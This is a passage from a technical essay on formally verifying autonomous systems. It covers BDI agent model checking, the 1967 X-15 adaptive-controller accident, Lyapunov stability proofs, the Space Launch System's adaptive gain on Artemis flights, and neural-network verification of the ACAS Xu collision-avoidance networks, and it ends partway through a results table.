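
x_f + v_f²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv_f) < x_l + v_l²/2B

Here x and v are the position and speed of the following car (f) and the leading car (l), A is the strongest acceleration, b the weakest braking, B the hardest braking and ε the longest reaction time. The left side is where the follower stops if it accelerates until it reacts and then brakes weakly. The right side is where the leader stops if it brakes as hard as it can.

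Dennis and colleagues print the formula without the term εv_f, which accounts for the follower's current speed during the reaction time. Suppose two cars with equal brakes are travelling at 30 metres per second, and the follower cannot accelerate further and has a reaction time of one second. Any gap counts as safe under the printed formula, but the follower covers 30 metres before it starts to brake. This may be only a misprint. But if the same error were in the code, AJPF would still verify the agent, because it treats "safe" as a belief that the agent may or may not receive. The group states that it assumes the calculation is correct.

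They answer the objection by verifying perception and control separately, with methods suited to each, and combining the results. The model checker proves that the agent does its job if certain assumptions hold, and other methods have to show that they do. For the search robot, the assumptions are that it believes it sees a person exactly when one is in its square, that it believes it is in a square exactly when it is there, and that the person stays still. Suppose the robot never believed it saw the person. It would then, by the theorem, believe at some point that it was in the person's square. It really would be there, by the second assumption, and so it would believe it saw the person, by the first. This is a contradiction, so the robot finds the person. An automatic prover confirmed this argument for the 3 × 3 grid. The argument fails if the person can move.

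This reply is logically sound, but it leaves the hardest part of the work to others. No real sensor is always right, and Dennis and colleagues doubt that anyone could guarantee that a satellite's plans always succeed. They would like theorems of the form "if the data and actions are right 98% of the time, then 97% of the time the agent stays out of situations it believes to be bad". Perception errors are even harder to bound when a neural network interprets images from a camera.

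### Putting the surroundings back into the model

Another option is to model the surroundings but leave their details open. *Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Ain, Kole and colleagues) does this for a single drone with a fixed mission policy. The model covers the drone's movement in steps through three-dimensional space, its battery, obstacles, no-fly zones and altitude limits. The user sets bounds, such as the maximum number of obstacles, but the positions remain unknowns.

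An SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions, then searches for a combination of surroundings and flight path that violates the mission's requirements. If it finds one, the engineer gets the map and flight path as a counterexample. If it proves that none exists, the mission meets its requirements in all surroundings within the bounds. Simulation can only sample these surroundings, because there are so many of them. Three obstacles in a space of 1,000 cells can be arranged in about 166 million ways.

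The result concerns the drone's actual position rather than its beliefs, so it comes closer to proving that "the action is safe". It holds only within the bounds and only for hazards in the model. AJPF, by contrast, covers any input on the list, including nonsensical ones, but proves nothing about what happens outside the agent.

### Decision-makers without readable beliefs

Many current decision-makers are neural networks, which contain no list of beliefs to inspect. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) advises engineers to write high-level decisions as explicit rules and to confine learned components to tasks such as recognising objects. Engineers can then still verify the important choices formally, but this advice is for designing new systems and gives no way to verify a network that already makes the decisions.

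*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) applies the vocabulary to agents built on generative AI, with memory as beliefs, and active plans and calls to software tools as intentions. The resemblance is limited because a language model can act against a warning in its memory. A GWENDOLEN agent's beliefs do determine its choice, since a plan cannot start unless its condition matches them. The paper also proposes a filter that decides when a candidate goal may become an intention, for instance after a feasibility check or human approval. If the filter is an ordinary program, engineers could verify it without understanding the model that proposes the goals.

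In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) give a GWENDOLEN agent this kind of limited role in a robot for inspecting nuclear sites. Conventional navigation software, which is probabilistic and unverified, drives the robot. The agent is a runtime monitor with a single rule, which is to stop the robot if it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres. They verified the agent with AJPF, and its connection to the navigation software with Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover. They then tested the whole system in simulation and in a laboratory. The proofs do not cover sensor data processing or message delivery between the robot's components. They establish that the agent gives the order to stop, but not how far the robot travels before it stops.

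## Adaptive flight control: from the X-15 crash to the Space Launch System

How a vehicle moves after a command depends on its mass, delays in its actuators and how the controller reacts to the resulting motion. A closed-loop property is a statement about how a controller and a physical system affect each other over time. Such properties are hardest to prove when the controller is adaptive, meaning that it keeps adjusting itself in use. Engineers have flown adaptive controllers since the 1960s, and one of these controllers contributed to the loss of an X-15 rocket plane and its pilot in 1967. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr et al., 2014) describes it as the first and only loss of a crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

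### A controller that kept turning itself up

The X-15 was an experimental aircraft that a B-52 bomber carried to 45,000 feet and dropped. The three X-15s made 199 flights between 1959 and 1968 and climbed as high as 354,200 feet (about 108 kilometres), as Barshi, Statler and Orr recount in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. Control surfaces have almost no air to push against at that height, but the air becomes much denser within a minute or two of descent. The controller's gain, the size of the correction it makes for a given error, therefore has to change throughout the flight.

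A higher gain makes an aircraft more responsive, but if the gain is too high, each correction overshoots and causes a larger one. The pilot selected the gain in two of the X-15s, but in the X-15-3 a device called the MH-96 selected it and also decided when to use the small rockets that turn the aircraft in thin air. According to Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky's *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, the MH-96 filtered its output for oscillations at about half a cycle per second, where its designers expected instability to appear. It lowered the gain when the oscillation passed a fixed threshold and raised it otherwise, which kept the gain just below the point of instability.

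Pilots generally rated the X-15-3 as highly as the other two aircraft or higher, especially during re-entry. Its designers also did not have to work out a table of gains for every speed and altitude. But the MH-96 had a known tendency to fall into a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation, when at or near its maximum gain. The controller also had no stability proof, because control theorists developed such proofs for adaptive systems only in the following decade.

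### Flight 3-65

Major Michael Adams flew the X-15-3 on 15 November 1967. The times below come from Barshi and colleagues.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | The B-52 releases the X-15-3 |
| 10:31:07 | At about 90,000 feet, the motor of an experiment starts arcing |
| 10:31:40 | Adams starts a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre, banks too far, and the nose begins to drift to the right |
| 10:32:51 | Ground control reports that he has passed the top of his climb, at about 261,000 feet |
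| 10:33:05 | Adams takes direct control of the small rockets but leaves the MH-96 on |
| 10:33:53 | The electrical disturbance ends |
| 10:34:01 | Adams reports that he is in a spin |
| 10:34:30 | The aircraft leaves the spin and enters an upside-down dive |
| 10:34:37 | The MH-96 enters a limit cycle |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft starts to break up |

The accident began with an electrical fault unrelated to adaptation. An off-the-shelf motor that moved a measuring probe in a wingtip pod had a high-voltage part, which arced in thin air and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system. NASA notes in a later article that the probe had flown on the X-15 before without trouble, but only at lower altitudes. Managers had not required tests under high-altitude conditions because they did not consider the experiment critical to the flight.

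The fault left Adams without reliable control for nearly three minutes and switched on warning lights for his flight-data computer and instruments. His attitude indicator had two modes, one for normal flight and one for precise experiments, and did not show which was active. His later control movements fit the normal mode, but the indicator was in the experiment mode. He did not correct the drift. The data reaching the ground had become erratic as soon as the arcing started, and one controller reported that Adams seemed to have a control problem. Yet 36 seconds before he reported the spin, Adams heard that he was in "real good shape". Barshi and colleagues conclude that he could very likely have recovered if ground control had aborted the mission when the malfunctions appeared. The accident board also suspected vertigo and, according to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his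 Aircraft*, recommended screening future X-15 pilots for it. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation had affected Adams during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres.

The adaptive controller did the most damage after the spin, when the aircraft was diving into thickening air and Adams had to raise the nose. The limit cycle swung the control surfaces from stop to stop at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second, which prevented the recovery. Barshi and colleagues attribute the break-up to the loads from this oscillation. They think the aircraft would probably not have broken up if Adams had switched off the MH-96 when he took manual control. He was supposed to do so, but overruling the controller depended on his remembering the switch at the busiest moment of the flight.

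NASA's engineers had known about the limit cycle and thought it harmless. Jeb Orr, who worked on the 2014 review, points out in NASA's article that it was harmless within its own subsystem but became dangerous when combined with the other failures.

Dydek and colleagues argue that a modern adaptive controller would have saved the aircraft. They simulated the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effect in the right-hand control surface. The simulated X-15-3 drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the top and fell into a spinning dive. With a new controller, which they call "provably correct", the simulated aircraft completed the flight. They conclude that all 200 or so X-15 flights would have ended safely with such a controller.

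That conclusion goes too far. They chose the 80% loss because it reproduces much of what happened, but the real aircraft came out of its spin and the simulated one never does. The real fault was also intermittent, and no proof about a controller covers a misread instrument. They proved that their controller keeps a mathematical model of the aircraft stable if the unknowns are of certain kinds, such as lost control effectiveness. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010) gives the design a less sweeping name, "gain-scheduled, magnitude-saturation-accommodating".

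### A stability proof

A small example shows how such proofs work. Let x be an unwanted motion, for instance the rate at which the nose is pitching up. Left alone, it changes at the rate ax, where a is a fixed number that nobody knows. If a is positive, the motion feeds itself. The controller adds a correction u:

x' = ax + u, with u = −kx and k' = gx²

The dash means "rate of change", k is the gain, and g is a positive number that sets the speed of adaptation. k rises as long as there is any unwanted motion. Once k is larger than a, the correction outweighs the growth and x shrinks.

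This sounds plausible, but x might run away before k catches up. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov found a way to exclude this without solving the equations. It uses a quantity V that resembles energy, in that it is never negative and the system can only lose it. Here we pick any number K larger than a and define

V = x²/2 + (k − K)²/(2g)

The rate of change of V is

V' = x·x' + (k − K)·k'/g = (a − k)x² + (k − K)x² = (a − K)x²

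The gain k has cancelled out. Because K is larger than a, V falls whenever x is not zero. V therefore never exceeds its starting value, which keeps both x and k within bounds. This limit on V is an invariant, like the condition on the gate and the robot arm, except that it holds through continuous time instead of from step to step. V falls at the rate (K − a)x² and cannot lose more than it had at the start, so x cannot keep returning to any fixed nonzero size and must tend to zero.

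The number K appears only in the proof. Adaptive control is attractive because engineers can build the controller without knowing K or a. With a small change, the proof also covers an actuator that has lost 80% of its effect. The gain then has to climb five times as high, and the controller raises it that far automatically. The proof fails if a fault reverses the effect of the controls, because a rising gain then makes matters worse.

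Suppose a and g are both 1, x starts at 1 and k starts at 0. Dividing x' by k' gives an equation whose solution is a circle, x² + (k − 1)² = 2. The motion grows to √2, about 1.41, after about 0.6 seconds, when k reaches 1. It then dies away, falling below 0.1 about three seconds from the start, and k settles at 1 + √2, about 2.41.

So x grows before it shrinks, and any limit the theorem sets on this growth is too loose for an aircraft designer to accept. With a = 10 and everything else unchanged, x peaks at just over 10, ten times its starting value. Even though the proof is correct, a real aircraft might break up before it reaches the state the theorem guarantees.

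### Noise and slow actuators

The gain k can never fall, because it changes at the rate x², which is never negative. In the model, k stops rising when x reaches zero, but a real sensor never reads exactly zero. Suppose vibration adds a jitter to the measurement at 20 cycles per second, with a root-mean-square size of 0.1. Even if the aircraft is perfectly steady, the jitter adds 0.1² = 0.01 to k every second for as long as the vibration lasts.

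This growth would do little harm if the model were complete, since any gain above a is stable in it. But the model assumes that corrections take effect at once. Suppose that each command instead passes through two actuator components in turn, each with a lag of 0.1 seconds. For a = 1 and a fixed gain k, motions of the form e^(st) are then possible when

(s − 1)(0.1s + 1)² + k = 0, or 0.01s³ + 0.19s² + 0.8s + (k − 1) = 0

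For a cubic with positive coefficients, all such motions die away exactly when the product of the two middle coefficients exceeds the product of the outer two. Here that means 0.19 × 0.8 > 0.01 × (k − 1), so k must stay below 16.2. Above that value, the aircraft swings back and forth about 1.4 times a second, and corrections arrive so late that they push it in the direction it is already moving.

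Starting from 2.41, the jitter raises k to 16.2 in about 23 minutes. A test pilot would have noticed no problem for at least the first 20 minutes. The swings that follow increase x², which makes k rise faster, and nothing in the controller can lower it.

*Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) showed that the leading adaptive controllers of the time had this weakness. By the end of the 1970s, theorists had proved that a family of these controllers was stable, but all the proofs assumed that the designer knew the system's relative degree, which measures how many stages of delay lie between a command and its effect. The relative degree is 1 in the example above, and the two actuator lags raise it to 3. Rohrs and colleagues considered the assumption unrealistic because every physical system has some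 fast behaviour that its model omits.

They traced the trouble to the way these controllers learn, which is by multiplying two signals, adding up the product over time and multiplying again. If both signals contain a wave of the same frequency, their product can have a nonzero average, in which case the sum keeps growing. The output is then a wave that grows steadily even though the input waves stay the same size. This part of the controller therefore has infinite gain, meaning that no finite number limits the ratio of output to input.

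The trigger can be either a command that oscillates at certain frequencies or a disturbance at any frequency, including a constant push or the 60-hertz hum of the electricity supply. Rohrs and colleagues backed their reasoning, part of which they call heuristic, with simulations. They concluded that engineers could not use the existing algorithms "with confidence in practical designs".

The stability proofs were correct, but they were about systems that nobody can build. When a control journal published the paper by Rohrs and colleagues in 1985, the editor noted that it had already been discussed for years and added a commentary by the control theorist Karl Åström. Researchers responded with controllers that cap the gain or let it decay. It took much longer to work out how much model error such a controller can tolerate. The MIT thesis *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled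 dynamics* describes this as a problem that remained open after the theory's foundations were in place.

### An adaptive gain for a Moon rocket

NASA's Space Launch System (SLS), the rocket for its Artemis flights to the Moon, has a conventional controller whose gains engineers choose in advance for each moment of the ascent. An added component called adaptive augmenting control can change those gains in flight. VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues (2023) explain why NASA wanted it in *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control*. A large rocket bends and its fuel sloshes, and a controller can amplify these motions if engineers have modeled them incorrectly. A Conestoga rocket was lost in 1995 because its engineers had miscalculated a bending frequency, and the controller kept swinging the engine nozzles until the hydraulic fluid ran out.

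The adaptive component multiplies the conventional controller's command by a number k, which is normally 1. Leaving out some filtering and the limits on k, it changes according to

k'/c = K_e·y_e − K_s·y_s − (k − 1)

where c, K_e and K_s are fixed positive numbers. The error term, y_e, grows when the rocket responds more sluggishly than a built-in reference model, and it pushes k up. The damper term, y_s, measures rapid oscillation in the steering commands, a sign of bending, sloshing or overworked actuators, and it pushes k down. The last part, k − 1, is the leakage, which draws k back to 1 when the other two are quiet. In the example of the previous section, the controller had only an error term, so its gain could never fall.

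The damper term derives from the X-15's MH-96 controller, which also monitored its own output for oscillation. The MH-96 raised its gain until oscillation appeared, whereas the SLS controller returns to the gain the engineers chose unless something is wrong. The SLS designers summed this up as "do no harm". They wanted the adaptive part to do almost nothing while the conventional controller was working adequately, and they kept the option of turning the adaptive part off.

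They also limited k, in early versions to between 0.5 and 2.0. Rocket engineers already require a conventional controller to remain stable if its gain is wrong by a factor of two in either direction, a gain margin of 6 decibels (dB). The limits on k match that margin. If the adaptation failed and k stuck at either limit, the rocket should still fly, as long as the model of it was accurate. But the margin is meant to allow for errors in the model, and k would have used it up at either limit.

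Limiting the gain also restricts what adaptation can achieve. If all the rocket's actuators lost 80% of their effect, as one surface did in the simulated X-15, the controller would need five times its normal gain but could provide at most twice.

### What NASA proved and what it tested

From 2014 to 2016, NASA's Engineering and Safety Center and the SLS programme assessed whether the adaptive gain was safe. VanZwieten, Hannan and Wall (2017), in *Evaluating the Stability of NASA's Space Launch System with Adaptive Augmenting Control*, describe what each method contributed and where it fell short. The usual analysis of a rocket's stability assumes a controller that does not change. The other usual method, Monte Carlo simulation, runs many simulated flights while randomly varying about 450 properties, from winds to engine thrust. The conventional controller copes with all of these variations,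 so the simulations barely test the adaptive part.

The team therefore tried a Lyapunov proof, but the design did not qualify for one because one signal drove the adaptation and k multiplied a different one. In the example above, the proof works because (k − K)x² from the adaptation cancels part of (a − k)x² from the motion, which requires the same x in both. The team had to use a single signal in both places, square the error in the adaptation rule for the same reason, and rearrange another part of the controller. It could then prove that the error term and the leakage drive the rocket towards stability, even if the conventional controller alone would not keep it stable.

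This proof has important gaps. With leakage, it shows only that the error ends up small, not that it reaches zero. It does not account for the limits on k, so the gain that the rocket needs might lie beyond them. It also leaves out the damper term, for which the team knew of no method of proof. The SLS programme adopted changes that the safety centre recommended, but the version that flew still had limits and a more complicated filter than the equation above.

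Engineers analysed the damper term with describing functions, an approximate method from the early twentieth century. The analyst assumes that the signal is a sine wave, works out how the controller changes its height and timing, and ignores any other frequencies that the controller creates. The method predicts when a limit cycle will occur and how large it will be. It helped the SLS engineers choose the controller's settings and remove some unwanted behaviour that had appeared in simulations. Orr's group also used it to explain the X-15's limit cycle, which Orr doubts that designers would have found through simulation alone. Because the method is approximate, it could still miss a limit cycle.

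Another method ignores how the gain adapts and uses the circle criterion to find a range within which the gain can vary over time in any way without causing instability. Checking that every fixed gain in a range is stable isn't enough, because a gain that changes within that range at the wrong moments can add energy to an oscillation. In the example with two actuator lags, fixed gains are stable up to 16.2, but if the gain k varies and never falls below 2, the criterion guarantees stability only up to about 7.2. The true limit may be higher, since the criterion is conservative.

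This analysis is the most useful one for a controller that changes in use, because it depends little on what the controller learns. The result still holds if engineers redesign the adaptation rule, as long as they keep the limits on k. VanZwieten and colleagues used it to judge whether those limits were reasonable, and they advise tightening them if later versions of the rocket have less margin. They also point out that the criterion assumes a gain without memory, whereas an adaptive gain depends on what has happened so far. The calculation uses a model of a healthy rocket, so it addresses whether adaptation could do harm, not whether it would help when the model is wrong.

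Evidence that adaptive control would help comes from simulations and flight tests. In a detailed simulation, engineers raised or lowered the controller's gain until the rocket became unstable, first with adaptation on and then with it off. Adaptation added about 5 dB of gain margin on average, enough for a controller that could tolerate twice the planned gain to tolerate about three and a half times the planned gain. It also slightly reduced the tolerance for delay, lowering the phase margin by about 5 degrees, compared with a guideline margin of 30 degrees.

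The team also ran Monte Carlo simulations with most of the variations doubled. Adaptation still made little difference, except that it improved steering when the two boosters burned out unevenly. Finally, engineers wrote 48 scenarios intended to push the controller to its limits or beyond. In one, the controller excited the rocket's bending so strongly that the actuators would have worn out without adaptation. With adaptation, they exceeded their specified workload near the end of the core stage's flight but did not wear out. In another, adaptation turned an instability into a small, steady limit cycle, which was acceptable in that scenario. VanZwieten and colleagues acknowledge that there may be failures nobody has thought of.

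In 2013, before this assessment, the controller had flown on an F/A-18 fighter whose software made the aircraft respond as slowly as the rocket. The aircraft flew 95 trajectories like those of an SLS launch. Most of the faults were simulated, but *In-Flight Suppression of a Destabilized F/A-18 Structural Mode*, by Wall, VanZwieten and colleagues, describes tests with a real one. The aircraft's fuselage bends about 9.5 times a second. The engineers added a filter that amplified this bending until the aircraft became unstable, and the adaptive controller then reduced its gain and suppressed the oscillation. This was the first time an adaptive controller had suppressed such an oscillation on a piloted aircraft.

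Ninety-five flights are weak statistical evidence of reliability. By the formula that Kalra and Paddock apply to cars, even 95 flawless flights under random conditions would give 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3%. But these flights are better evidence than their number suggests, because engineers chose conditions in which the adaptive part had to act, and ordinary launches rarely provide such conditions.

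### The gain on Artemis I and Artemis II

The SLS first flew on 16 November 2022, on the uncrewed Artemis I mission. For most of the ascent, k stayed within 10% of 1. Between 110 and 130 seconds after lift-off, as the boosters were burning out, k moved further from 1 in the axis that turns the rocket left and right. Engineers had expected this, and the change stayed well within the range they had predicted in simulations.

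VanZwieten and colleagues report that after the boosters had gone, k was more active in the roll axis than the simulations had shown, probably because of friction in the bearings on which the engines swivel. *Gimbal Bearing Friction in the SLS Core Stage Thrust Vector Control System* explains that NASA's control engineers had long regarded this friction as negligible, and data from the Space Shuttle, which used the same engine mounts, seemed to confirm it. The friction was a real case of the unmodelled behaviour that Rohrs and colleagues had warned about. *Flight Performance and Stability of Space Launch System Core Stage* (Wall, Russell and colleagues, 2023) reports that it was apparent before launch, when the engine-steering system missed its performance specification in a test firing on the ground. In flight, the limits and the leakage left little room for the friction to cause trouble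 through the adaptive gain.

Artemis I supports the claim that the adaptive controller follows the "do no harm" rule, because the rocket flew normally and the adaptive part stayed nearly idle. For the same reason, the flight provides almost no evidence that adaptation would rescue a rocket in trouble.

Artemis II carried four astronauts into space on 1 April 2026. In an early assessment, NASA (2026) reported that the rocket met its objectives and delivered the Orion spacecraft precisely to its intended position, but gave no figures for the adaptive gain. Engineers cannot infer the gain from this accuracy, because the conventional controller could have achieved it with k at 1 throughout. They also cannot assume that the figures from Artemis I still apply, because NASA had since added strakes to steady the airflow around the boosters and changed the time of booster separation by several seconds.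 Separation comes close to the part of the flight in which the gain moved most on Artemis I.

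## Aircraft collision avoidance: proofs about a neural network that still allowed collisions

A collision-avoidance system tells an aircraft which way to turn, climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. All large commercial aircraft must carry one called TCAS. The ACAS X family is its intended successor, and the variant for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, advises only on turns. Researchers tried storing ACAS Xu's advice in a set of small neural networks, which don't change in flight, unlike the adaptive gain of the Space Launch System. These networks became one of the most popular test cases in neural-network verification. Researchers proved many properties of them, but the networks could still steer an aircraft into a collision.

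### From a decision table to 45 networks

The designers of ACAS X compute its advice instead of writing it by hand. They model encounters as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which aircraft move partly at random, sensors give uncertain information and every outcome has a penalty, large for a collision and small for an unnecessary alert. An algorithm called dynamic programming works backwards from the end of an encounter to find the advice with the lowest expected penalty in each situation. The results go into a table that the aircraft uses in flight.

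The ACAS Xu table takes seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its bearing, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they are at the same height, and the previous advisory. It returns one of five advisories: a weak or strong turn to either side, or "clear of conflict". The table needs more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes an early prototype that replaced the table with 45 networks taking up less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the heights match. Each has 300 neurons in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. The network scores every advisory, and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

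The networks sometimes do better than the table because their outputs vary smoothly, while the table's jump from one entry to the next. But a computer can check every entry in the table, and it can't check a network's infinitely many possible inputs one by one. Developers of collision-avoidance systems had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues considered too few to rule out faults between the simulated points.

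### Which advisories are safe

The table can be unsafe because an optimiser that minimises the average penalty may produce a table that allows a rare collision if preventing it would cause many false alarms. In 2015, Jeannin, Platzer and colleagues therefore asked which advisories are safe in which situations, regardless of what the table contains. They studied the version of ACAS X that tells pilots to climb or descend.

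They used differential dynamic logic, a language for proofs about programs that control moving things. Its programs can assign values, test conditions, choose between actions, repeat themselves and let time pass according to differential equations. A claim about a collision-avoidance system has roughly this form:

`start -> [(advise; fly)*] separated`

The square brackets, which earlier meant "always", now contain a program. The statement after them, here that the aircraft are separated, must be true after every possible run of that program. The star allows any number of repetitions, so the proof covers runs of any length. The "advise" step permits every advisory that passes a test, and such a set of permitted actions is called a control envelope. The proof holds for any controller that stays within the envelope, just as the gate proof held whichever planner ordered the robot cell's four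 actions.

A simplified case shows what such a test looks like. An intruder flies level, and our aircraft is h feet above it with vertical speed v. The advice is to climb at a faster rate w, and the aircraft gains vertical speed at the rate a. In t seconds the two will be within 500 feet of each other horizontally, and by then they should be at least 100 feet apart vertically. The advice is safe if

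h + wt − (w − v)²/2a ≥ 100

While the aircraft follows the advice, h and v grow and t shrinks, but the left side of the condition stays the same, so the condition is an invariant. Once the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally, t is zero or negative, and the condition then implies that h is at least 100 feet. The controller may switch to other advice only if that advice passes its own test, and it can always keep the old advice, so it always has a safe option. For an aircraft flying level at the intruder's height, with a = 8 feet per second squared and an advised climb of 1,500 feet per minute, the advice is safe if at least 5.6 seconds remain.

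Jeannin and colleagues proved an envelope of this kind safe. They also found counterexamples in the table, which showed that the original proposal for ACAS X was unsafe, as Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) recount in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*.

### Two straight-line cases for every neuron

Checking a network takes a different technique because its 300 neurons interact. Each neuron in the ACAS Xu networks multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results, and applies a function called ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative sum into 0. In each of these two cases, the output is a linear (straight-line) function of the input. If we know which case applies to every neuron, the whole network is linear, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear conditions, can quickly determine whether a forbidden output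 is possible.

A simple network has one input x and two neurons. The first neuron receives x, the second receives −x, and the output is the sum of what they pass on. If x lies between −1 and 1, the output cannot exceed 1, and checking two cases proves it. If the first neuron is active, x is positive, so the second neuron passes on 0 and the output is x, which is at most 1. If the first neuron is inactive, the output is −x, which is also at most 1.

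A network with 300 neurons could have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, a number with 91 digits. Reluplex, the algorithm of Katz and colleagues, postpones splitting the problem into cases. It starts with values that break some of the conditions and fixes the violations one at a time. For example, to look for an x between 0 and 1 for which the small network's output is at least 0.5, it starts with all values at 0.

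| Broken condition | Repair |
|---|---|
| The output is at least 0.5 | Set the output to 0.5 |
| The output is the sum of what the neurons pass on | Let neuron 1 pass on 0.5 |
| Neuron 1 passes on its input if that is positive, otherwise 0 | Set neuron 1's input to 0.5 |
| Neuron 1's input is x | Set x to 0.5 |
| Neuron 2's input is −x | Set neuron 2's input to −0.5 |

Neuron 2 already passes on 0, so every condition now holds and x = 0.5 is the answer. Reluplex found it without splitting. It splits on a neuron only after repairing that neuron five times. It also tracks the range each value can take, which often determines a neuron's case without a split, as the first neuron's case determined the second's in the proof above. In the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about 10% of the neurons often determined the cases of all the others.

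Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple problems about two of the networks, with a four-hour limit per problem. Reluplex solved all eight. The best general-purpose solver solved three, and two solved none.

### Why some networks will always be hard

No such trick is likely to work for every network, because the problem is NP-complete. This means that a proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but a fast method for finding one in every case would also quickly solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

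The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. A puzzle consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to make all of them true at once. If true is 1 and false is 0, this clause has the sum s = A + B + (1 − C). A single ReLU neuron can compute 1 − max(0, 1 − s), which is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. The network adds up these values for all the clauses. Its output can equal the number of clauses exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a method that verifies every network quickly would also solve every puzzle quickly.

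The argument works only if each input is 0 or 1, but a network also accepts every value in between. The condition that Katz and colleagues print to exclude those values still allows 0.5. Requiring x − max(0, 2x − 1) to be 0 fixes the argument, because for inputs from 0 to 1 this is true only when x is 0 or 1.

NP-completeness is a milder obstacle than Rice's theorem, which rules out a checker that is correct for all programs. A ReLU network has finitely many combinations of active and inactive units, so a search through all of them eventually gives the right answer, but it could take longer than a human lifetime.

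### What Reluplex proved

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties that the networks ought to have.

| Situation | Required output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower | Score of "clear of conflict" below a fixed limit | Proved for 41 networks, out of time for 4 |
| Similar to the above | "Clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network, refuted for 35 |
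| Intruder directly ahead (two properties) | Never "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 networks each |
| Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right turn | Proved for 1 network |
| Large vertical separation | No strong turn | Out of time |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice weak left | "Clear of conflict" or weak left | Refuted |

They proved the remaining three properties for one network each. The 35 refutations were acceptable behaviour, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice. The last refutation was a real fault: at one point, a network disagreed with the lookup table it was meant to reproduce. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

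All ten properties are open-loop, meaning each concerns a single output for given inputs. A proof that the network advises a turn when an intruder is straight ahead doesn't show that the turn is sharp enough, or that the advice one second later won't undo it. Katz and colleagues left it to future work to verify that following the advice avoids collisions.

### Searching backwards from a collision

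Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove the closed-loop property that aircraft following the advice never collide. To make the task as easy as possible for the system, they assumed that sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows every advisory exactly and at once, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies in a straight line. They defined a collision as the aircraft being at the same height and less than 500 feet apart horizontally. The encounter begins when the intruder comes within 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles).

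A forward search would have to follow every possible encounter, and most encounters end harmlessly. Bak and Tran started from the collisions instead. Only relative position matters, so they placed the intruder at the centre of the map, flying east, and divided all possible collisions into cells:

- 4 squares for the position of our own aircraft
- 11 ranges for its speed, from 100 to 1,200 feet per second
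- 12 ranges for the intruder's speed, from 0 to 1,200 feet per second
- 240 headings, 1.5 degrees apart
- 5 previous advisories
- 2 vertical situations, with the aircraft level with each other throughout or approaching the same height

These multiply to 1,267,200 cells. For each cell, the algorithm calculates where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. It then runs the networks on those earlier positions and keeps only the positions where the networks would have given the advice that leads into the cell. It repeats this, going back one second at a time. If no earlier positions are left, that collision can't happen. If the search gets back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet, it has found a complete flight from a legitimate start to a collision.

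This works because the system is modified to round inputs to a grid before they reach a network, which leaves only finitely many possible inputs. In effect, the rounding turns the network back into a large table, so the algorithm can run the network on every possible input without analyzing what happens inside it. The size of the network hardly matters, and the rounding errors that affect other verifiers do not arise.

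A proof that the rounded system is safe doesn't carry over to the original one. A collision found in the rounded system may also occur in the original, which is easy to test by replaying it without rounding. If the collision disappears, the algorithm halves the grid spacing and tries again. Bak and Tran prove that this process eventually either proves a rounded system safe or finds a collision in the original.

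They found collisions, usually in less than a minute, and these also happened in the original system. In one, a fast intruder comes into range and the system immediately orders a turn, but our aircraft is too slow to get out of the way. A longer range might have helped. In another, more worrying case, an intruder is catching up from behind and our aircraft is already moving out of its path. The system orders a turn that takes our aircraft back into that path, so it would have been safer in this encounter without a collision-avoidance system.

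A third collision comes at the end of a 159-second encounter with an intruder flying at only 390 feet per second. A few seconds before the end, the advice switches from weak left to strong right. At that moment the intruder is directly behind the aircraft, where its bearing jumps from −180 to +180 degrees. Both values describe the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider the jump a likely cause of the collision.

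### A proof for fast aircraft, and 300 million simulations

Many of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried again with our own aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. Using a finer grid, they proved the rounded system safe at these speeds. The search covered 3.7 million cells and took about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. The proof failed for speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, and after further refinement they found a collision in the original system at 964 feet per second.

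This proof covers few aircraft, because even airliners normally cruise at less than 1,000 feet per second. It also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on, each flying at 1,000 feet per second, close at 2,000 feet per second, so they could cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in half a second, between two checks. Bak and Tran note that known methods would extend the analysis to continuous time by enlarging its starting sets.

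They also measured how well random simulation would have done. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters for each vertical situation, drawing speeds and directions evenly from the whole operating range.

| | Aircraft level throughout | Aircraft approaching the same height |
|---|---|---|
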